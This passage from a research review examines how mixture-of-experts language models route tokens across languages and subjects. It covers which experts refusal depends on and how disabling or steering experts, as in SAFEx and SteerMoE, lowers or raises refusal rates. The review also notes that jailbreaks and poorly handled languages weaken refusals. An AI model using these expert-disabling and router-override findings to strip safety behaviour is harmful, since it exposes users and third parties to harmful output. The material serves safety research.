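The better a model's comprehension of a language, the more closely the routing in its middle layers matched the routing for English. Bandarkar and colleagues measured comprehension with Belebele, a reading test on the same FLORES passages. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between accuracy and divergence from English was between −0.80 and −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. Routing for Bambara, a West African language on which the models scored close to chance, stayed far from English routing at every depth. Models are therefore least capable in the languages whose routing differs most from English, which somewhat limits the help they could give with a harmful request.

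Related languages share experts. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared how 13 languages are routed in the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Russian and Ukrainian had similar routing, as did Japanese and both written forms of Chinese. The paper also examined Arabic and Persian as a group, which share a script but not a language family.

The tokens that languages share may affect the choice of experts more than language family does. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, compared 14 languages in OLMoE after further multilingual training. In the final layer, languages with more tokens in common had more similar routing, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence. The correlation with language family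 was only 0.11 in magnitude. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, had very similar routing, while routing differed between English and Dutch, which belong to the same family but share only about 9%.

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured the original OLMoE and found that its routing entropy was much lower for other languages than for English, especially in the middle and later layers. Lower entropy means that tokens are concentrated on fewer experts. The toy layer's prose profile (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05), for example, has an entropy of 1.16 nats, equivalent to spreading tokens evenly over $e^{1.16} \approx 3.2$ experts. In the final layer, routing for the other languages diverged little from one language to another but strongly from English. An English-centred model thus seems to have a small group of experts that process most non-English text, whatever the language.

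This pattern is close to what the rare-expert hypothesis requires, but multilingual training weakens it. The researchers trained OLMoE on another 35 billion tokens, with documents split equally among seven languages. Other languages then used more experts, though still fewer than English. Divergence between languages stayed roughly stable in the middle layers and rose mainly in the final ones. Hebrew similarly spread over more experts in the Qwen and Nemotron models after Hebrew-enriched training.

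When the researchers adapted this model to six more languages, training the experts that all languages used was especially useful. Updating about six language-specific experts and five widely shared ones in each of the last two layers gave an average of 83.6% on a grammar test, compared with 77.7% for updating the 20 most language-specific experts per layer. If safety training works similarly, its effect on widely shared experts could carry over to other languages even when the language-specific experts change little. The experiment tested grammar, so whether refusals transfer would need a separate test.

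### Overriding the router

Chen, Cai and colleagues disabled the experts most tied to each language to test whether differences in routing matter or are a harmless by-product of different vectors. For each of ten languages, they took the 15 most-used experts in a layer. They labelled an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for over 40% of the expert's frequencies summed across all ten. Such an expert runs at least six times as often on its own language as it does, on average, on the other nine.

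They then gave Qwen3-30B-A3B maths problems in eight languages, blocking each language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers. The averages below are over the eight languages.

| Layers blocked | Average accuracy | Swahili accuracy | German accuracy | Average share in the right language | German share in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 54.8% | 88.8% | 90.9% | 86.0% |
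| Early | 73.1% | 6.8% | 85.6% | 92.0% | 86.8% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 48.0% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 86.0% |
| Late | 78.4% | 20.4% | 90.4% | 56.9% | 12.4% |

Blocking a language's exclusive experts in the early layers made the model misread the problems, while blocking those in the late layers often let it solve them but answer in the wrong language. Blocking those in the middle layers made little difference, probably in part because there are few of them. Blocking another language's experts usually did little harm, so the effects are fairly specific to each language. But blocking Bengali's early experts lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 34.4%, which suggests that the two languages depend on some of the same experts.

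Researchers have also pushed routing towards the English pattern. Bandarkar and colleagues subtracted each expert's activation frequency on ordinary English text from its frequency on English maths or medical text. They picked experts with a large positive difference, usually over 0.3. When the model answered questions in other languages, they changed routing only in the middle layers, either raising these experts' scores by half a standard deviation or giving them the highest score.

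Favouring certain experts in the middle layers raised average accuracy on maths problems in ten other languages from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. On medical questions in 13 languages, the gains were between 0.7 and 1.0 points. Accuracy on Swahili maths rose by 9.6 points in gpt-oss-20b, but accuracy on Thai maths fell by 4.4 points in Qwen3. The researchers tuned the method separately for each model, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they are. Performance got worse when they extended the method to layers just outside the middle zone, or switched experts off instead of favouring them.

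These small gains show that routing causes part of the gap between languages, but most of the gap remains. Qwen3 scored 95.2% on the same maths problems in English. In a similar experiment, Chen, Cai and colleagues steered routing for six languages towards experts associated with English, which raised the average score from 80.8% to 82.7%. Swahili scores rose by 7.2 points, while Japanese and German scores did not improve.

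### How routing differs between subjects

Early accounts conflict on whether experts specialise by subject. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, OLMoE's developers reported in 2024 that text from different domains activated markedly different experts, while Mixtral's developers found little specialisation that year. DeepSeek added shared experts to its models to absorb common knowledge and leave the routed experts free to specialise. Yet *MoE Lens* (2026) reports that only a few experts in DeepSeekMoE ran much more often on any domain than an even split would give.

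Mixtral's result may be partly due to upcycling, the explanation Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give. In upcycling, developers make the initial experts by copying the feed-forward network of a trained dense model. The copies start out identical, so at first it makes no difference which one the router picks for code and which for law.

The number of experts probably matters too. If all experts are used equally, each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens. If law supplied 5% of the training text, even an expert that processed every legal token would still draw four-fifths of its tokens from other subjects. An expert in Kimi K3.1 Pro processes only about 1.8% of tokens, so it could process legal text alone. Having few experts also limits how uneven routing can become, because an expert can process at most 100% of tokens, which is 4 times the even share in Mixtral and 56 times in Kimi K3.1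 Pro. Having many experts therefore makes specialisation possible but does not guarantee it. Testing the effect would require training models that differ only in their number of experts, which none of these comparisons did.

Experts can specialise by language even in a model that has few of them. In gpt-oss-20b, whose routing differs little between subjects, Bandarkar and colleagues found 63 experts out of 768 whose activation frequency was at least 0.3 higher in some other language than in English. If the model used its experts evenly, each would have an activation frequency of 0.125. Rarely chosen experts may therefore be a greater concern in this model than the comparison between subjects suggests.

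The strongest case against specialisation by subject comes from *The Illusion of Specialization* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026). They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine areas. In the layers they highlight, the same two to five experts, which they call a standing committee, held between 30% and 70.5% of the router's weight across areas. The sets of top experts for two areas had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.87, which for sets of eight means sharing seven or eight experts.

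These figures probably exaggerate the sharing. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end in the same way whatever the subject. Their Gini coefficients (0.90 to 0.95) are also much higher than the 0.43 to 0.58 that other researchers measured over whole texts, though differences in models and methods may explain part of the gap. PreMoE, which compared domains, and Chen and Yao, who compared Wikipedia with code, both found little overlap among the busiest experts. A change in the kind of text, such as from prose to code, may affect routing more than a change from biology to law within the same exam format.

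Subject labels may also be too coarse. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's output into a small number of active features chosen from about a million. Because the layer adds up its experts' outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert contributed mainly to features about Java and Android, another to features about web pages, and a third to features about geography and weather. Counting how often each expert runs on "code" would not distinguish the Java expert from the web-page expert.

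An expert's influence on a feature can also be much larger than its weight. In the same layer, the top-weighted expert held 23% of the weight on average, but the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. Each of the 128 experts dominated some features. This makes it more plausible that a single neglected expert could matter if refusal depended on a feature it dominated, though Zhuo and colleagues did not test this.

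Subject and language affect routing in different layers of a model. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared mathematical and medical text with ordinary English, routing diverged most in the middle layers, whereas differences between languages were greatest in the early and late layers. The divergence between subjects was also smaller overall. At a threshold of 0.3, no expert in any of the four models was specialised both for another language and for maths or medicine. A harmful chemistry request in Swahili might therefore activate Swahili-specific experts near the input and output, and chemistry-specific ones in between.

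Routing can also change once a model starts to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that in later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model read them. The routing diverged as the model wrote its answer to the exam question. In Ling-mini, pairs of prompts with nearly identical routing sometimes led to answers with very different routing, and nothing in the prompts indicated which pairs would. Because the model writes its refusals, a study that measures routing only on prompts may miss the experts that matter for refusal. The language profiles above share this weakness because they come from existing passages, not text the model wrote.

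### New experts, or the same ones in other proportions?

Text can have a high divergence from English without being routed to experts that English seldom uses. Suppose a four-expert layer sent all English to expert 1 and all Swahili to expert 2. The two languages would share no experts, and their normalised divergence would be ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. The toy layer's prose and code both use all four experts, in different proportions, yet their divergence would be 1, the maximum. The measure suits comparisons between layers, but it can't distinguish a switch to different experts from a change in how much the same experts are used.

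Changes in individual experts are more informative. In one layer Bandarkar and colleagues show in detail, only three experts ran much more often on Swahili than on English, while most ran slightly less often. They report the same pattern for nearly all models, layers and languages. If the share of tokens routed to each of three experts in a Qwen3 layer rose by 0.3, those experts would together take about one more of the eight places available for each token. Most places would still go to experts whose use had changed little.

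The gain alone doesn't show how rarely these three experts were used in English. An expert that rises from 0.01 to 0.35 fits the hypothesis, but one that rises from 0.40 to 0.74 was already used often in English. The blocking experiment gives indirect evidence that some were rarely used in English. When Chen, Cai and colleagues blocked Swahili's exclusive experts in the early layers, maths accuracy fell by 48 points in Swahili but rose slightly in English, from 92.8% to 94.4%. The model evidently doesn't need these experts for maths in English. The loss of Lithuanian in models pruned using English text is further indirect evidence.

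Most non-English text therefore probably goes to experts that English also uses, in somewhat different proportions. A few experts per layer seem to be important for some languages but not needed for English, and these are concentrated near the input and output. If the middle layers determine whether a model refuses, text in languages the model handles well would mostly go to experts that English safety training also affected. Languages it handles poorly would have less of this protection, though that may not be why refusals are weaker in them.

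It is less clear which languages have the most experts of their own. Chen, Cai and colleagues report in their main analysis that English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts, but Swahili and Bengali have the most in their totals for individual languages. Languages such as German and French have few in both.

None of these researchers measured activation frequencies on safety data. Bandarkar and colleagues did measure them on English instructions, but only in maths and medicine, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tracked expert use on a few pairs of prompts. Neither covers the broad mix of instructions that a chat model is trained on. For comparisons between languages, the English baseline was usually FLORES or another collection of ordinary text, and an expert that is idle on that may be busy on chat, code or refusals. A direct test would compute

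$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i:\;p_i^{\text{safety}} < c} p_i^{\text{new}}$$

S is the share of all selections on new text that go to experts whose frequency on the safety data is below a cut-off c. If prose stands for the safety data in the toy layer and c is 0.2, only expert 4 counts as rare. It receives 0.1/2 = 5% of selections on prose and 0.9/2 = 45% on code. If S for Swahili were close to S for English, that would count strongly against the hypothesis in that model, while a much larger value would confirm that text shifts towards under-trained experts. The calculation needs only an open model, a safety dataset and some translated text.

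### When routing goes wrong

Specialised experts can make a model more or less robust to unfamiliar input, depending on whether the router still picks the right ones. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) shows this in a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one for each kind of input, and every number outside the block for its own kind is zero. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in that block. Random noise of variance σ² then disturbs every number, including the zeros.

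A dense predictor uses all the blocks at once. In the mixture of experts, a router picks one expert, which uses only its own block. Take the case where each block is a single number with variance s and the correct answer is that number. If a share π of inputs are of each kind, the lowest possible average squared errors are

$$R_{\text{experts}} = \frac{\sigma^2 s}{s + \sigma^2}, \qquad R_{\text{dense}} = \frac{\sigma^2 s}{\pi s + \sigma^2}$$

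Since π is less than 1, the dense predictor has the larger error. It picks up noise from blocks that contain no information about the answer, which a correctly chosen expert does not use.

With two equally common kinds, s = 8 and σ² = 1, the errors are 8/9 ≈ 0.89 and 8/5 = 1.6. If the noise variance quadruples after training but the router still chooses correctly, the experts keep their advantage. Sun and colleagues cause misrouting by adding a strong signal of the wrong kind, so the router picks the expert for that signal. The last row below shows the example with this signal at 1.5 times its normal strength.

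| Situation | Error with experts | Error of dense predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise as in training | 0.89 | 1.60 |
| Four times the noise variance, right expert | 3.26 | 5.44 |
| Strong signal of the wrong kind, wrong expert | 23.0 | 13.1 |

The misrouted expert's prediction depends entirely on the irrelevant number. The dense predictor is also affected by that number, but it still uses the relevant one. Sun and colleagues claim only that dense models can do better under misrouting in some cases, including when there are just two kinds of input.

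The results of an image-recognition test are consistent with the favourable half of this theory. A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model were about equally accurate on clean pictures, at 84.8% and 84.3%. Under the heaviest noise, the mixture-of-experts model's accuracy fell to 59.7% and the dense model's to 46.6%. But the mixture-of-experts model used higher-resolution pictures (384 pixels across instead of 224) and a different training recipe, so its sparse design may not fully explain its advantage. The test also didn't force the router to choose the wrong experts.

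Misrouting should do less damage in a language model, which runs several experts per token and does much of its computation outside the routed experts. Unfamiliar text may still make its routers less certain. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the words of ordinary passages, the router's highest softmax score fell on average. A lower score doesn't prove that the router chose wrongly, and scrambled English is a poor test of how routers handle Swahili or an unusual writing style.

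The steering experiments come closer to measuring misrouting in real use. Favouring the English maths experts raised accuracy in other languages by one to three points on average, so the routers had evidently been choosing slightly worse experts than they could have. But the theory defines the right expert as the one that gives the most accurate answer, regardless of safety. A router could send Swahili to the experts that handle it best, and those experts might still have processed very little safety data.

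## Which experts run on harmful and adversarial requests, and which does refusal depend on?

Which experts run depends much more on a request's language and subject than on whether it is harmful. Jailbreaks affect which experts are busiest more than harmfulness does, perhaps only because their text is unusual. Refusal depends on some experts far more than on others, since disabling fewer than 1% of a model's experts can make it refuse noticeably less often. How often an expert runs is a poor guide to whether refusal depends on it.

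### How SAFEx looked for safety experts

*SAFEx*, by a team from Shenzhen University and ByteDance, starts from three groups of prompts. The first contains plain harmful requests from public safety benchmarks, such as requests about fraud and illegal activities. The second contains the same requests turned into jailbreaks by paraphrasing, adversarial changes or a new framing. The third contains harmless prompts.

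The team ran each model on these prompts and counted how often every expert ran. A single count depends on which prompts are in the sample, so they used a statistical technique called stability selection. They drew several samples from each group, listed the most-used experts in each sample and kept only the experts that appeared on every list. An expert that makes one list because of a few odd prompts will probably miss another. However, the samples all come from the same collection, so the method reduces the effect of chance but doesn't account for a change in the kind of request.

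The next step compares the lists. Suppose a small model gives these results:

| Prompts | Stably busy experts |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | A, B, C, D |
| Jailbreaks | A, B, E, F |
| Harmless prompts | A, C, G, H |

Experts A and B run often on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. SAFEx treats them as detection experts, which recognise harmful content however the user words it. Experts C and D run often on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks. SAFEx treats them as safety-control experts, which produce the refusal, because models usually refuse plain harmful requests but often comply with jailbreaks.

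These definitions don't use the harmless prompts. Expert A therefore counts as a detection expert, even though it is used heavily on all prompts and may just process common English words. Experts E and F, which are used heavily only under attack, belong to neither group, although they most resemble the experts in the rare-expert hypothesis. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* later focused on a similar group, the jailbreak-implicated experts.

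To check the detection experts, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from one expert's average output whether a prompt is harmful. In Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, these probes did better than probes trained on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. The detection experts' outputs therefore contain information about harmfulness, but the rest of the model may not use it. This information may also already have been in the vectors that the experts received, put there by attention and earlier layers.

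The test of the safety-control experts was more direct. The team disabled them and counted how many plain harmful requests each model still refused.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

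A 22-point drop is large for 0.2% of Qwen3's experts. But the model still refused more than 70% of harmful requests, so most of its refusals don't depend on these 12 experts alone.

SAFEx reports no comparison with disabling 12 random experts, or 12 equally busy ones, so some of the drop could be general damage to the model. Two other results suggest that general damage isn't the whole explanation. When the team skipped the repeated sampling, they got a different set of 15 experts, and disabling those lowered Qwen3's refusal rate by only 7 percentage points. When Siddiky and colleagues disabled random experts that accounted for about 5% of DeepSeek-MoE's routing on malicious prompts, the number of refusals fell by an average of only 5.6%. The result for the 15 experts is also a reason for caution, because a modest change in the analysis cut the effect by two-thirds.

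A bigger limitation for our purposes is that SAFEx searches only among the experts used most on plain harmful requests. The paper's appendix charts the 200 most-used experts for each kind of prompt, and if the search used the same cut-off, it excluded about 97% of the experts in Qwen3. The search would probably miss an expert that ran on 1% of tokens, even if refusal depended on it. SAFEx shows that refusal depends on some frequently used experts, but leaves open whether it also depends on rarely used ones.

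### What jailbreaks change

SAFEx also reports that jailbreaks changed which experts were used most, while harmless prompts produced a pattern similar to that of plain harmful requests. The charts for Qwen3 support the first claim better than the second. Of the ten experts used most on plain harmful requests, only one or two were also in the top ten for jailbreaks, and only two or three were in the top ten for harmless prompts. With 6,144 experts, small changes in frequency can change which ones make the top ten, so comparing the full distributions would be more informative.

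Even a large shift in routing would be hard to interpret, because jailbreaks often wrap the request in a fictional setting or odd instructions. A harmless question in the same wrapping might change the routing just as much, but SAFEx has no such control group.

The team's counts also include the tokens that the models generated, and Qwen3 refused 93.6% of the plain requests but only 45.2% of the jailbreaks. Some of the experts that distinguish the two groups may therefore just be ones that help write apologies or instructions. In that case, part of the change in routing would result from the model's compliance rather than cause it.

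### Are mixture-of-experts models easier to jailbreak than dense ones?

SAFEx concludes that mixture-of-experts models are significantly more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense models. Its main evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, where jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 points in the mixture-of-experts model and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. The paper's figures for two other model families do not fit this pattern.

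| Family | Drop in mixture-of-experts model | Drop in dense model | Difference | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 48.4 points | 27.8 points | 20.6 points | 3.3 billion against 32 billion |
| Qwen1.5 | 35.4 points | 33.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.7 billion against 32 billion |
| Mistral | 23.8 points | 21.4 points | 2.4 points | 12.9 billion against 7 billion |

A general weakness of the architecture should show up in all three families, but the difference is tiny in two of them. The Qwen3 result also has confounds, including that the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters on each token. Size is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the Qwen1.5 pair has a similar mismatch and hardly any gap.

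The two models in the comparison may also have been trained differently. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba put its flagship models through four stages of post-training but trained its lightweight models by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The two models' safety training could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to experts.

However, one comparison found a mixture-of-experts model harder to jailbreak than a smaller dense model. Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), tested Qwen3-30B-A3B against the dense Qwen3-4B, which uses about as many parameters per token. Both refused every plain harmful request. Standard jailbreak templates succeeded 6.9% of the time on the mixture-of-experts model and 17.7% on the dense one. A more persistent attack succeeded on 10 of 50 requests to the mixture-of-experts model and 22 of 50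 to the dense one. The paper is a weak source because it credits SAFEx to the wrong people, and its experiment identified refusals by keywords and compressed only the mixture-of-experts model to 4-bit numbers.

Taken at face value, the two Qwen3 comparisons are compatible. The mixture-of-experts model was harder to jailbreak than a dense model about the size of its active part, and easier to jailbreak than one about the size of the whole model. We would expect roughly this pattern if resistance depended on overall capability. Neither study isolated the effect of the architecture, which would require giving the same safety training to a dense and a mixture-of-experts model of similar ability.

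### Harmful intent and routing

Siddiky and colleagues measured routing on 500 malicious and 500 benign prompts in OLMoE and the four models from SAFEx's disabling experiment. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between routing on the two kinds of prompt was between 0.0074 and 0.0408 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Yao's figure for Wikipedia and code comes to 0.37 bits, at least nine times as high, though they measured a different model. The malicious and benign prompts also came from different collections, so some of this small divergence may reflect style or subject rather than intent.

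Siddiky (2026) found much the same in an earlier study of Mixtral, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, which compared only ten prompts of each kind and classed 216 of the model's 256 experts as shared. Fang, by contrast, measured an average divergence of 0.194 in Qwen3, several times the October figures. Fang used far fewer prompts than the October study, so chance and differences in subject probably had more influence on the result.

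Routing seems to depend mainly on a request's subject. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report that it follows topic more than harmful intent. Routing diverged by 0.10 between harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and structure, and by about 0.23 between randomly paired ones. Siddiky and colleagues found lower values, possibly because averaging over hundreds of prompts smooths out the peculiarities of each one.

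A low divergence rules out a wholesale change of experts on harmful requests, but one expert per layer could still go from nearly idle to very busy. Suppose a layer selects 8 of 128 experts, and one of them runs on 1% of tokens in harmless prompts and 31% in harmful ones, while the others lose tokens in proportion. The divergence in that layer would be only about 0.016 bits. Siddiky and colleagues weight every layer equally, so this change would add about 0.0003 bits to the model's total if it happened in just one of 48 layers. If it happened in every layer, the total would be 0.016 bits, well within the range they measured.

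Siddiky and colleagues also found that malicious prompts used somewhat fewer experts. In OLMoE, for example, about 75 fewer of the 1,024 experts accounted for 90% of all selections. *MESA*, a 2026 method for spreading safety over more experts, starts from the similar observation that routing is more uneven on safety data than on general data. If safety-training examples resemble these malicious prompts, a slightly smaller group of experts would get most of the safety training.

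### Frequency against sensitivity

Most studies of this kind, including SAFEx and SteerMoE (a method for steering behaviour through the choice of experts), identify important experts by how often they run. Siddiky and colleagues compared this with a measure of influence, the model's sensitivity to each expert. Sensitivity is how much the model's predictions change when the router's parameters for that expert change very slightly. The gradient gives this sensitivity for all the experts at once.

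They ranked experts by how much higher their sensitivity was on malicious prompts than on benign ones, and made a second ranking from the same difference in frequency. They then disabled the top experts from each ranking, using five set sizes in each of the five models, and counted refusals on 100 other malicious prompts. At equal set sizes, disabling the experts ranked by sensitivity lowered refusals more than disabling those ranked by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random selections in all 25.

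The sensitive experts tended to be in later layers, which might have explained their larger effect. To check, the researchers chose new sets by frequency, with the same number of experts in each layer as the sensitive sets. The sensitivity ranking still did better in 23 of 25 comparisons and tied in the other two. The table gives the results for the largest sets in this test.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after, chosen by sensitivity | Refusals after, chosen by frequency |
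|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11 of 256 | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

In Qwen3, the 57 experts chosen by frequency affected 1 of 94 answers, while the 57 chosen by sensitivity affected 20. None of the answers were incoherent, so the models had not simply broken down.

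The 25 comparisons are weaker evidence than they sound, because the five sets for each model overlap heavily (each larger set contains the smaller ones) and all use the same 100 prompts. It's more realistic to treat them as five results, one per model, that mostly agree. If the two rankings were equally good, one of them would do better in all five models by chance about 6% of the time.

With 100 prompts, a few answers can also decide a comparison. The single exception, Qwen3 with ten experts disabled, rested on a difference of three refusals, with 90 left under the frequency ranking and 93 under the sensitivity ranking. In Siddiky's earlier study of Mixtral, the unmodified model refused 24 of 100 requests in one run and 34 in another. Disabling five experts chosen by frequency reduced the 24 to 14, and disabling five chosen by sensitivity reduced the 34 to 22. Both reductions are about as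 large as the difference between the two unmodified runs, so neither ranking was clearly better. The October study avoided most of this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token.

Its largest effect, a 74% fall in refusals in OLMoE, comes from the model least suited to the test. OLMoE initially refused only 34 of the 100 requests, so losing 25 refusals was a large percentage fall. Qwen3 lost 20 refusals, but from 94, a fall of 21%. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, also found OLMoE's safety training weak, with the unmodified model complying with 64% of harmful requests. OLMoE's refusals also seem unstable, since disabling random experts made them more frequent. The results from the other four models deserve more weight, and their largest falls in refusals were between 13% and 28%.

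Another weakness is that the gradient is not directly connected to refusal. Siddiky and colleagues computed it from how well the model predicts the words of the user's prompt, without including any answer. An expert could therefore score highly because it helps the model understand malicious prompts, and disabling it might reduce refusals because the model can no longer identify the request. They found no incoherent answers or refusals on 100 benign prompts, but they did not test whether the model still understood difficult questions. A gradient computed from the probability of refusing would be a more natural choice and might identify different experts.

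The result is more convincing because the ranking and the test used different collections of malicious prompts. Those for the ranking came from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and those for the test came from AEGIS2.0. The ranking evidently captured something that carries over from one collection to the other.

### Were the sensitive experts rare?

The figures in the October study, *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, suggest that the experts behind refusal tend to be heavily used, though its title might imply that they are often obscure. The researchers sized each set so that its experts together received a given share of the routing on malicious prompts, up to about 5%. In Qwen3, that took 57 experts, or 0.93% of the total. On average, each of these experts received about five times an even share of the routing and ran on roughly a third of all tokens. Experts in the corresponding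 sets in OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE received about two and a half times an even share, and those in Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral slightly more.

A few of these experts could be rarely used despite the average, and the researchers don't report the frequency of each one. The method is also biased towards experts that run. In many models, an expert that never ran on the prompts would have a sensitivity of zero, because the scores of unselected experts don't affect the output. Even so, these figures agree with SAFEx's finding that most of the experts known to matter for refusal are used often.

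Frequent use of an expert clearly doesn't mean that refusal depends on it, since disabling the experts chosen by frequency had little effect. Fang similarly disabled the five experts in Qwen3 whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and the model still refused everything. But SAFEx also chose experts by frequency, and disabling only 12 of them in the same model lowered the refusal rate by 22 points.

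The likely reason is that the studies counted different tokens and compared different kinds of requests. SAFEx included the tokens of the answers and compared plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, so its safety-control experts ran more often where models usually refuse than where they often comply. Siddiky and colleagues seem to have counted only prompt tokens, and compared malicious prompts with benign ones. An expert that runs while a model writes a refusal would stand out in the first comparison but could be missed in the second. The two studies also used different test prompts, so this explanation needs checking, but it suggests that "frequency" is too vague to be called a good or bad guide to safety without specifying which tokens are counted and what they are compared with.

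### How a rarely used expert could still matter

Frequency is an average over all tokens, and refusal may depend on only a few of them. Potraghloo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that safety training mostly changes the first tokens of an answer. An expert that runs only on the first four tokens of a 200-token answer would have a frequency of 2%, well below the 6.25% it would have if all experts in Qwen3 ran equally often. Yet it would run when the model begins to refuse or comply.

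Suppose also that the log-odds of refusing at that point are 2, a probability of 88%. If our rare expert contributes 3 and the rest of the model contributes −1, removing the expert lowers the probability to 27%. Removing an expert that runs on every token but contributes only 0.1 lowers it to 87%. We couldn't tell which expert matters more from how often each one runs.

This shows only that a rare expert could be decisive. Removing little-used experts had only a weak effect in *GateBreaker*, which suggests that few of them are. In some cases the removal strengthened refusal. That fits the rare-expert hypothesis if the removed experts favour compliance, but the effect need not be specific to rare experts, because disabling random experts in OLMoE also increased refusals.

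Potraghloo and colleagues found that running fewer experts per token to save time also makes models less safe. This doesn't directly contradict GateBreaker, because the dropped experts are those with the lowest weights for a particular token, and they may be used heavily for other tokens. But it does show that small contributions to each token can't always be removed safely.

There is also evidence that refusal doesn't require a fixed set of experts. Marbut and colleagues found that refusal can be altered through a single direction in a model's activations, even though the model's routing varies, and that differences in how often experts run are a poor guide to this direction. Experts and attention in many layers can contribute to the direction, and later layers can use it regardless of which experts produced it. To stop a refusal, a neglected expert in a late layer would then have to cancel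 a signal that other parts of the model had already produced.

How often an expert activates on safety data indicates how much safety training it received and limits how much it can affect answers to similar requests. GateBreaker's result is therefore less reassuring than it appears, because the same rarely used experts might have a large effect on text that activates them often. To test this, researchers would have to disable or replace those experts on such text, for instance in a language that uses them heavily, and measure whether the model refuses more or less often.

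## What happens to behaviour when experts are switched off or favoured?

Changing which experts run, without retraining, can make a mixture-of-experts model refuse more often or follow a document more closely. The largest published gains are 20 percentage points in safety and 27 in faithfulness to a document, each from one model on one test. A later comparison found gains of only 2 to 4 points against jailbreaks. When researchers dropped the experts with the smallest weights for each token to save time, three of nine models complied with harmful requests more often.

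All these experiments override the router, so they can show that the choice of experts affects behaviour, but not that unfamiliar text alone would cause a router to select experts that produce harmful behaviour.

### How SteerMoE selects and steers experts

In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) describe SteerMoE, a method that finds experts linked to a behaviour and changes how often they run. They tested it on six models with 11 benchmarks.

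The method starts from pairs of inputs that show opposite behaviours. For faithfulness, which means answering from a supplied document instead of from memory, one input contains a Wikipedia passage followed by a question, and the other contains only the question. The researchers counted expert use on the question alone, so they compared identical words. For safety, both inputs contain the same harmful request, followed by a stock refusal in one and a harmful answer in the other. The researchers counted expert use on these responses.

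Each expert's score is its risk difference, the gap between its activation frequencies on the two sets of inputs:

$$\Delta_i = p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}$$

An expert that runs on 50% of tokens in the first set and 30% in the second scores 0.20. One that goes from 1% to 5% scores only 0.04, though its use increases fivefold. An expert can therefore score high only if it runs often in at least one of the two sets.

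Fayyaz and colleagues chose this measure because ratios are unstable for experts that rarely run. They also tried the log-odds ratio, which would reverse the ranking of these two experts (1.65 for the rarer one against 0.85). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they switched off increasing numbers of the experts most associated with answering from memory and measured faithfulness on a test where the unmodified model scored 81%.

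| Experts switched off | Chosen by risk difference | Chosen by log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 84% |
| 200 | 93% | 84% |
| 500 | 97% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 78% |

This is weak evidence against rarely used experts being important, since the log-odds ratio tends to select more of them. But the ratio also selects experts whose counts differ by chance, and the test measured faithfulness, not refusal.

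SteerMoE steers a model by changing the router's scores while the model runs. It takes the logarithm of each softmax score, then sets a favoured expert's score just above the highest or an unwanted expert's score just below the lowest. The router then picks its top k experts from the altered scores as usual.

In the toy layer, the four experts have scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the two with the highest scores run. If SteerMoE favours expert 4, that expert moves from last place to first and runs alongside expert 1, each with about half the weight, while expert 2 drops out. If SteerMoE switches off expert 1, experts 2 and 3 run, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Switching off an expert therefore also brings in one that the router had ranked lower.

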